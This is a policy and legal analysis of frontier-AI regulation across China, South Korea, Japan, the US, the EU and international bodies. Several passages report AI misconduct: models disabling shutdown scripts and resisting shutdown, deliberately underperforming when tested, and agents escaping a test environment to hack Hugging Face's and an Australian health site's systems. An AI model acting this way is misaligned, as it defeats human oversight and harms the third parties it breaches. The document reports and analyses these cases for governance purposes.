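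China's rules on research ethics partly fill this gap. Since December 2023, institutions that do ethically sensitive research have needed an ethics committee. Certain projects also need a second review by experts, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that could endanger safety or health. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run news weekly Liaowang, lists ethics review measures specifically for AI among the rules that departments have since issued. Ethics review can therefore begin while a model is still in development, but it is a weaker check than the CAC's because an institution's own committee does much of the reviewing.

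### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Measures are departmental rules, which rank below laws passed by the national legislature. Amendments that added AI to one of those laws, the Cybersecurity Law, took effect on 1 January 2026. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* traces the change to requests from legislators, local governments and members of the public for the law to respond to AI.

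The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, to improving ethical rules, and to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. It places no duty on developers.

Other parts of the amendment may affect AI companies more. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes that the amendment raised fines for cybersecurity violations and widened the law's reach abroad. The maximum fine for the most serious failures is now 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. An AI company could owe that much if, for example, poor security led to the breakdown of critical infrastructure, but the fine would be for the security failure, regardless of how advanced the model was.

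### Loss of control in China's safety framework

Official concern about uncontrolled AI appears mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in 2024 and has revised every September since. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties.

Version 2.0 of the framework came out in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that it showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The new version added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Daily (2025) quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called the new emphasis on keeping technology under human control a "major leap". He wrote on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term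 survival as well as national security and social stability.

TC260 released the current version on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Anthropic researchers had just warned that AI could escape human control, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that their warnings had drawn attention in China.

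TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) begins with a concern close to the usual worry about AGI. Its preface observes that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. The framework then deals with loss of control at several levels:

- A *model* may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions.
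- An *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, may decide to attack other computers in pursuit of a legitimate goal.
- For society as a whole, AI may escape human control altogether.

The framework supports the first point with industry-reported cases. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to shut down. Others deliberately performed worse once they discovered they were being tested. Others broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real outside systems. The last case closely matches the July incident at Hugging Face, though the framework does not name any company.

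TC260 treats these as signs that models may become harder to interrupt and their safety test results harder to trust. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans that keep AI under human control at all times. It also recommends grading risks by where and how widely people use an AI system and by how intelligent the system is. The intelligence criterion could put a more general system in a higher risk grade, which the Interim Measures cannot do.

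The framework matters more than its legal status suggests, because TC260 also wrote the content tests that the CAC uses in its reviews. If TC260 turned its concerns about deception or self-replication into tests, the CAC could probably add them to those reviews.

### China's plans for general AI and a national law

Chinese policy documents use the term "general artificial intelligence", mostly when promoting the technology. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior decision-making body, called for attention to both developing general AI and preventing its risks. The following month Beijing's city government issued 21 measures to promote the technology. They offered help with computing power and data, supported research into new routes to general AI, and proposed testing lenient regulation in the city's main technology district.

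The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or a general-purpose model. Many of Beijing's measures concern ordinary large language models, so they are weak evidence that the city government meant human-level AI. Whichever meaning it intended, the measures gave developers no safety duties.

China still has no general AI law, though preparations have sped up. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans but left it out in 2025. The justice minister said in March 2026 that the government would speed up research on AI legislation, and the planning agency repeated the commitment in July, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, promised on 3 November to speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" law.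 Wang also mentioned safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, which could cover training and internal use if legislators made them binding.

In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin argue for taking time to legislate. They say sector-specific rules fit the risks better than one general law, and that courts and local experiments can show what works before the legislature acts. They would later move the rules on filing and security assessment into higher-ranking legislation to make them easier to enforce.

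Several Chinese provinces and cities are already experimenting with AI legislation. According to the magazine Liaowang, bills in Jiangsu, Hangzhou, Nanjing and elsewhere mainly support the industry but also contain firmer safety rules. Jiangsu's draft would let people demand an understandable explanation of an algorithm's decision in fields such as medicine, finance and justice. Hangzhou's would require companies to assess how explainable and fair their algorithms are. Experts told the magazine that questions such as who is liable when AI injures someone need to be settled nationally, and they want a law to specify that AI has no legal personality.

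This gradual approach has worked reasonably well for chatbots, because officials could correct the rules as problems appeared. It is less convincing for loss of control, the most serious risk. If the framework is right that AI may soon develop faster than people can foresee, a few years of local trials could leave that risk without binding rules when they are most needed.

### South Korea's compute threshold

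South Korea's AI Basic Act and its *Enforcement Decree*, the government regulation that fills in the details, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act defines artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. The definition doesn't specify how well a system must perform, so it covers simple tools as well as anything that might be called AGI.

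The Act's main duties fall on three kinds of AI, which can overlap:

- *Generative AI* must be identifiable to users, and companies have to label what it produces.
- *High-impact AI* may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, for example in recruitment and loan decisions. Its operators must manage risks, protect users, keep records and ensure that a person can intervene.
- *High-performance AI* has passed the compute threshold, and Article 32 applies safety duties to it.

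The law firm Cooley (2026) gives the threshold as at least 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives the same number in operations per second, which is a measure of computer speed, but the decree counts the total operations used in training. The Stimson Center also notes that a system can be both high-impact and high-performance, in which case its operator has two sets of duties.

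The figure is almost identical to California's and ten times the EU's. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach it, several times as many as most developers have reported using.

Training compute may not be the only test of whether the rules cover a system. The science ministry adds details to the decree through notices, and Baker Botts, another law firm, describes a "compute-and-risk gateway" in the draft versions. By the firm's reading, the drafts also cover systems otherwise designated as frontier or high-risk. If the final rules work this way, officials could apply them to a dangerous model that took relatively little compute to train.

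### What South Korea requires above the threshold

Under Article 32, the operator of a high-performance system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The operator must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report to the ministry on how it has carried out these duties. The Act does not require the operator to get the ministry's approval before release or to publish a framework like California's.

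These duties are broad enough to include loss of control, although the Act does not regulate it separately. They may not apply to a model that its developer never offers to anyone. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim defines an AI developer under the Act as someone who develops *and provides* AI, so a company that used a model only to speed up its own research could argue that it did not provide the model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that the Act itself gives little detail on which companies in the supply chain owe which duties.

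The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a company that can afford to train with 10^26 operations. If a company broke Article 32, the ministry would first order it to correct the problem, and could fine it only if it ignored the order. The order would probably matter more to the company than the fine. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so companies are unlikely to face any before late January 2027.

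*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the frontier safety duties a world first. That is true only if the comparison is limited to countries, because the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025 and California's law since 1 January 2026.

The main criticism came before the government finished the decree. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, objected that the Act's definitions include ordinary tools. It also called the compute threshold blunt and said officials should judge how systems perform instead of asking for reports on process. The objection about definitions applies mostly to the rules for high-impact and generative AI. The safety duties start at 10^26 operations and cover so few systems that they can hardly burden ordinary software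 companies.

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, which calls the law "innovation-first". The remaining provisions, which cover a national plan and a new headquarters, took effect in September.

Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025, official English translation) covers "artificial intelligence-related technology", which means technology that artificially reproduces human abilities such as cognition, reasoning and judgement, together with the systems that use it. Both AGI and a simple spam filter would clearly fit this definition, and the Act does not distinguish between them.

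Companies that develop or use AI must try to use it well and cooperate with government measures. The Act does not specify any tests or reports, and it sets no penalty for a company that refuses to cooperate. Its more specific provisions are for the government:

- It must prepare guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, in line with international standards.
- It must study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and can then give companies guidance, advice and information.
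- It must adopt a national AI plan, which the Cabinet first did in December 2025.
- It must run an AI Strategic Headquarters, whose members are the prime minister, as chair, and all the other ministers.

Japan's Cabinet Office says the country needs the law because it is behind in developing and using AI and because many citizens are worried about the technology. Heavy legal duties might put Japan further behind, so the government expects existing laws to deal with most harm. The new Act lets the government gather information and tell companies what it expects of them.

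Japan's 2024 AI Guidelines for Business are not legally binding, but they go further than the Act does in addressing frontier models. They recommend that companies with advanced systems assess and reduce risks before and after release, following principles that Japan negotiated with the other G7 countries.

This approach is defensible because Japanese companies often follow ministries' guidance without a legal order, and officials can revise guidelines much faster than a statute. But the leading frontier developers are American and Chinese. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that, according to discussions in parliament, the Act should apply to foreign companies too. Applying it to them means little more than asking them to cooperate, and a foreign developer has less reason than a local one to worry about its relations with a Japanese ministry.

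### Licensing, compute thresholds and guidance compared

| | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Interim Measures, 2023 | AI Basic Act, in force 2026 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 |
| What triggers the main duties | Offering generative AI to the public | For safety duties, mainly 10^26 operations of training | Developing or using AI |
| Official clearance before release | Yes, for most public chatbots | No | No |
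| Main sanction | Suspension of the service, or fines under older laws | Up to 30 million won | None |
| Treatment of loss of control | Non-binding framework | Part of a general duty to manage risks | Voluntary guidance for advanced AI |

China's method gives the state the most power over a release, since the CAC can keep a chatbot from the public until it passes. It is also the most expensive for companies, and much of the effort goes into controlling political speech, which has little to do with the dangers that concern the EU or California. A democratic country could use the same procedure to test for other things, such as whether a model helps people make weapons or resists being shut down. It would still need another rule for models that are never released to the public.

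South Korea's threshold is easier to apply, and it avoids burdening companies with no frontier model. Like the American thresholds, it will become a less accurate measure of capability as algorithms improve. Japan's guidance avoids that problem, but it works only if companies choose to cooperate.

The three countries also differ in how quickly they could respond if AI became much more dangerous. China could add new tests to its filing procedure without waiting for the national law. South Korea's government can change the compute threshold by amending the decree, without a legislative vote. Japan can issue new guidelines at any time, but it would need another statute to fine developers who ignore them.

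## Which older, general laws already apply to advanced AI?

Most of the laws that bind AI developers do not mention AI. A company that sells a dangerous product, misleads its customers or breaks into someone's computers is legally responsible whatever technology it used, and regardless of how much compute was used to train its model. These laws can therefore cover small developers and unreleased models that the frontier AI laws leave out. But they mostly apply after harm has occurred, and some depend on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to establish when an AI system acted on its own.

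The Hugging Face break-in shows the difficulty. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, in a closed environment with one link to the outside. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts that the models found a flaw in that link on 9 July and entered Hugging Face's live systems two days later. They took about 17,000 actions there in under two days, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to break in.

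### Suing a developer in the United States

An American injured by AI can usually try two kinds of claim, both governed mainly by state law. In a *negligence* claim, they must show that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it was careless, and that this caused their injury. Under *strict product liability*, even a careful manufacturer has to pay if its product was defective.

Lawsuits over chatbots tend to use both theories. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both theories, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim for wrongful death. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, also claim wrongful death, according to MLex's *California litigation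 over chatbot safety*.

Strict liability applies only to products, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is one. Law professor Robin Feldman says in the Daily Journal article *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* that the core question is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. She expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against how fixing it would affect the product. Claimants will probably find it easier to argue that an AI agent is a product, because an agent that deletes files or runs code does more than supply information.

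Harm that the developer did not foresee is a problem under both negligence and strict liability. A negligent company is normally liable only for the kind of harm that a reasonable company would have foreseen, though not necessarily exactly how the harm would happen. Under strict liability, which ought not to depend on foresight, many states still judge a design by whether a safer alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks.

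### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*), and member states have until then to write it into national law. AI systems already on sale by that date stay under the 1985 rules unless an update or the system's own learning changes them so much that they count as new products.

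A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The recitals add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. This would suit a claim over harm caused by a system that can learn any task.

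The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

1. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
2. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
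3. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI works inside.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not just its own knowledge, could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this *development-risk defence* for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

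The defence is hard to reconcile with the recital on unexpected behaviour. A developer could argue that nobody could have predicted what its model did. But a court could well decide that the model's tendency to behave unpredictably was itself a defect the developer could have discovered, because researchers have published many examples of models deceiving people and escaping from tests.

### A worked case: an agent damages a stranger's server

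Suppose a shop uses an AI purchasing agent that a start-up built on a large developer's model. The shop asks the agent to find cheaper stock. The agent breaks into a wholesaler's server to read its prices and, in the process, corrupts the wholesaler's records and its owner's family photos. The wholesaler loses €2 million in sales.

In the United States, the wholesaler could sue all three companies for negligence, but it would have to show what each did wrong. For example, the shop may have given the agent too much freedom, the start-up may have left out basic restrictions, or the developer may have known that its model hacked computers when that helped it reach a goal. Even if the wholesaler won, it might not recover its lost sales, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases, and corrupted data do not always count as damaged property.

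In the EU, the wholesaler cannot claim under the directive, because only individuals can. For the €2 million, it would have to rely on national laws that generally require it to prove fault. The owner can claim for the photos, which were not used for work, if restoring them costs money. Both the start-up and the developer could be liable for the full amount if the model was defective, and neither can exclude this by contract. The shop is not liable under the directive because it only used the agent.

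| | US negligence | US strict product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | People and businesses | People and businesses | Individuals only |
| What they must prove | Carelessness, damage and causation | A defect, damage and causation | The same as strict liability, with presumptions that help the claimant |
| Purely financial loss | Often excluded | Usually excluded | Excluded |
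| Harm the developer did not foresee | Covered if a reasonable developer would have foreseen that kind of harm | Covered in principle, but many states ask whether the risk was foreseeable | Covered unless the best available knowledge could not have revealed the defect |

The directive's exclusion of financial loss matters for AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive makes companies that sell agents under their own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It also notes that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear losses from its AI agent.

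The EU directive also has a gap for models in testing. A manufacturer is exempt from liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. A developer whose model escaped from a test in California could probably prove this, although American negligence law has no such exemption.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault under national laws, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament argued about reviving it in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a new law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But while the AI Act lets regulators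 fine a developer, the fine does not compensate the company that the developer hacked. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly says the summer's incidents showed that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when big developers' experiments go wrong.

### Consumer protection cases

Public authorities can act against a company without waiting for a victim to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits, so the agency can act before any injury occurs.

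The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, the same day the company pitched investors on its stock market listing.

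The FTC's investigation has not yet led to a public complaint. If the FTC brings a case, claims about marketing may be easier to argue, because it could compare what a company promised about safety with the company's own records. It would need to explain more to show that a break-in at another company injured *consumers*.

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming, among other things, that the company violated the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

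Private claimants can also use this kind of law. Michael Lines, Kristie Carrier and the parents of Adam Raine allege that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

The California law would be much harder to use against frontier development as a whole. A private claimant must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice, and a general danger to humanity does not meet that requirement. A judge may also think that legislators should decide whether to halt a whole industry.

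### Criminal intent when an AI acts alone

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told a Senate hearing that the reports on Hugging Face would read like a criminal indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

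But no employee did those things. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised, and a court cannot convict a model. A company can be guilty of a crime through its staff, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that this depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Charging the staff as accomplices would not avoid the problem because, as Just Security points out, accomplices must have taken part deliberately. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

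Part of the Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue that running a capable hacking model with reduced safeguards and an internet connection could count as reckless under this provision. They cite the 1991 Morris case, in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through computer networks and caused damage without further direction from him.

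This part of the Act requires intentional access, though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its models contained, which weakens the comparison. Above the Law likens the test to removing a car's brakes for a crash test and finds no criminal recklessness.

This defence gets weaker with each incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to be surprised can say it didn't know its agents might hack someone. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government health website around September. Knowing that another breach might happen is not the same as intending it, but it would help to prove recklessness or negligence.

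Nobody had filed criminal charges by mid-October, although President Trump ordered prosecutors in June to prioritize cases of hacking with AI. Mills reports that California's attorney general is making inquiries, and that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Act to operators of AI agents.

California has partly dealt with the issue in civil cases. Since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system has been unable to argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit is based on California's own hacking law, which applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without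 permission.

The new rule removes one excuse, but the nonprofit still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The nonprofit also has to show that it can sue over another company's servers, since the hacking law gives a claim to the owner or lessee of the computers or data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the nonprofit wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

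### Weapons laws, export controls and emergency powers

Other federal laws give the government more power before any harm occurs. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 study by the Institute for Law & AI, examined whether the government could use existing laws to track and license frontier models and the chips they need. It found that existing laws could not support a complete system, but several could support part of one.

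The Defense Production Act was one of the most promising of these laws. It lets the president demand information from companies, as President Biden did, decide which contracts they must fulfil first, and allocate scarce materials. LawAI suggests that the government could in theory reserve AI chips for developers that met its safety conditions, but considers this unlikely because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The Act also protects companies from antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the president approves, which could include an agreement to pause the largest training runs. The powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the 2019 renewal ran until September 2025.

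LawAI also expected new uses of export controls, and one came in June 2026 with the action against Anthropic's models. These controls are powerful because "export" includes letting a foreigner in the United States use a controlled item. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw the model from everyone. According to Lawfare, Alan Rozenshtein calls the controls a de facto "kill switch" for frontier models and says they raise serious due process problems. The controls generally do not apply to published software, so the government could restrict a model that a company sells but have no similar power over an open model that anyone can download.

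LawAI ranked the laws on biological and chemical weapons lower. They punish people who knowingly develop such weapons or help others do so, and a developer whose chatbot helped a terrorist would rarely have known about it. The rules on dangerous pathogens control who may possess the pathogens themselves, which a model does not contain.

### Whether the old laws are enough

General laws have advantages over a new AI statute because nobody has to predict which models will be dangerous, and a court can judge what a company did with all the facts available. In *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, Klarman and Conner (2024) wanted governments to start by vigorously enforcing the laws they already had. The International Center for Law & Economics wants federal guidance on how existing statutes apply to AI, and an act of Congress to override conflicting state laws on how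 companies design and train models.

The threat of a lawsuit can also make companies more careful before anything goes wrong. Cohen and colleagues already advise clients to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, along with who approved it and how they planned to contain the model. The new frontier laws may strengthen this effect, because a claimant could use a developer's published safety framework as evidence of the care it should have taken.

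This incentive fails for the largest disasters, because no company can pay for them. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million, because it can't lose more than it has. A $200 million safeguard that removes the risk would therefore be worth its cost to society but not to the company. If the disaster happened, the victims would recover at most 5% of their losses.

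LawAI proposes changes to liability law that would help, including strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and larger punitive damages to deal with catastrophes that nobody can insure against. Awarding these larger damages in smaller cases would make a company pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still has the money. But this works only if smaller cases come first, and a model's first serious failure could also be its worst. Rules that apply before release therefore seem necessary for catastrophic risks, and liability is better suited to the more frequent and limited harms that courts can measure.

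Liability also requires a defendant. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) argues that liability can work when a company is clearly responsible but does not cover agents with no owner. An example might be a copy of an open model that keeps itself running on rented servers and can't be traced to a person.

*Law-Following AI* argues that developers should design agents to refuse orders that would break existing laws, and that frontier models can already understand ordinary legal language well enough to make this realistic. An agent that reliably refused such orders would be safer even if it had no owner. But developers sometimes have to reduce a model's refusals to find out how well it can hack, as OpenAI did in July, and during those tests everyone else's safety would depend entirely on how well the model was contained.

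## What do international agreements and official reports say about general intelligence?

No treaty in force regulates AGI. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a binding treaty on AI in general in May 2024, but too few governments have ratified it for it to take effect. Everything else at the international level is advice, and much of it doesn't use the term AGI. The official reports that discuss AGI make different recommendations. An advisory body to the US Congress wants America to build it before China does, while experts reporting to former presidents of the UN General Assembly want an international convention that could include licensing.

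### What the Council of Europe's treaty covers

The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for short, is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers the whole lifecycle of AI systems and is open to countries outside Europe. The Convention binds states, so companies have duties only under the laws their governments use to carry it out.

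Under Article 3, a state must apply the Convention to its own authorities and to any company acting for them. It must also address the risks that other companies create, either by applying the Convention's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, so developers in Europe can expect few new duties from the Convention, if any.

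The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires states that join it to give people a way to challenge AI decisions that significantly affect their human rights. They must also make sure that someone identifies, assesses and reduces the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 16, each state has to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. A government worried about AGI could rely on that article, but it covers particular uses of AI, and each state decides for itself whether to restrict them.

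The Convention has three exemptions that matter for advanced AI:

- A state does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law and respect the state's democratic institutions.
- National defence is outside the Convention altogether.
- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

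A defence ministry could therefore build AGI without the Convention applying. A company's unreleased model would usually be exempt too, although the condition on testing could make the Convention apply to some experiments. A state could reasonably decide that the Convention covers a test like the one OpenAI's models escaped from in July, since an AI that gets onto another company's servers may be able to reach people's private data.

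### Why the treaty is not yet in force

The Convention is not yet in force, although some websites describe it as such. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the Convention still needs at least four more ratifications, including three from members.

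The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which starts with the fifth ratification. Even if all four missing ratifications had arrived in December 2026, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

The United States and the United Kingdom signed the Convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but neither has ratified it. China has not signed. The Convention therefore leaves out most of the computers on which companies train frontier models. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China about 15%, according to the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

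### The OECD's definition and principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the principles, which are not legally binding, governments and companies should respect human rights, explain how AI systems reach their results, keep the systems safe and make someone accountable for them. The 2024 version adds that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

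The OECD's definition of AI has had more legal effect than its principles. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The EU's AI Act, the Framework Convention and California's SB 53 all use versions of this wording.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has no minimum level of ability, but a 2023 change to it is relevant to more autonomous systems. The OECD replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". The revised definition clearly covers a model that picked up an unintended goal in training, which might have been in doubt under the original.

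The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, also come close to measuring AGI, although no law refers to them. They rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas, including language, problem solving, social interaction and physical manipulation. Level 5 means roughly human ability. A system that reached level 5 in all nine areas would meet most definitions of AGI. This is a stricter test than many of those definitions set, because several of the areas involve robots.

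### Two scientific assessments that make no recommendations

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Its first co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel is not allowed to recommend policies. It is also not allowed to study military AI, so its findings leave out autonomous weapons and any attempt by an army to build AGI.

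The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) once, in a list of things that people have meant by "AI". The report is mainly about general-purpose AI, which the panel defines as systems that can perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. This definition resembles the definitions of AGI based on learning, but it does not compare the system with a human.

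Several of its findings would apply to AGI all the same:

- There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and there is growing evidence of cases in which they have not.
- Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share.
- On one set of AI research tasks, agents did better than human researchers when the work took up to two hours, but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel calls these results a floor, because models have improved since.
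- Evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone.

Burnell and colleagues also want evaluators to test whole systems, although many laws attach their duties to models.

The panel calls its central idea the *evidence dilemma*. Governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. In the year between two of the panel's annual reports, that length would grow by a factor of between 3.3 and 8, so a government that waited for each report before deciding anything would always be working from a description of much weaker systems.

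The panel can also publish shorter briefs. It released the first in September, about the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". As in the EU's Code of Practice, the system does not have to match human intelligence. Bengio said three conditions had come together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

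The brief gives two possible explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem that better practice could fix. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better containment would help in either case, but if the second explanation is right, it might stop working once agents understood the safeguards well enough to plan around them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns against treating the uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable.

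Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that edition has over 100 authors, 1,451 references, and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries, the EU and other international bodies.

This report, too, is about general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. The first edition, in January 2025, distinguished general-purpose AI from AGI, which it described as a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks. Two shorter updates followed in late 2025, before the second edition.

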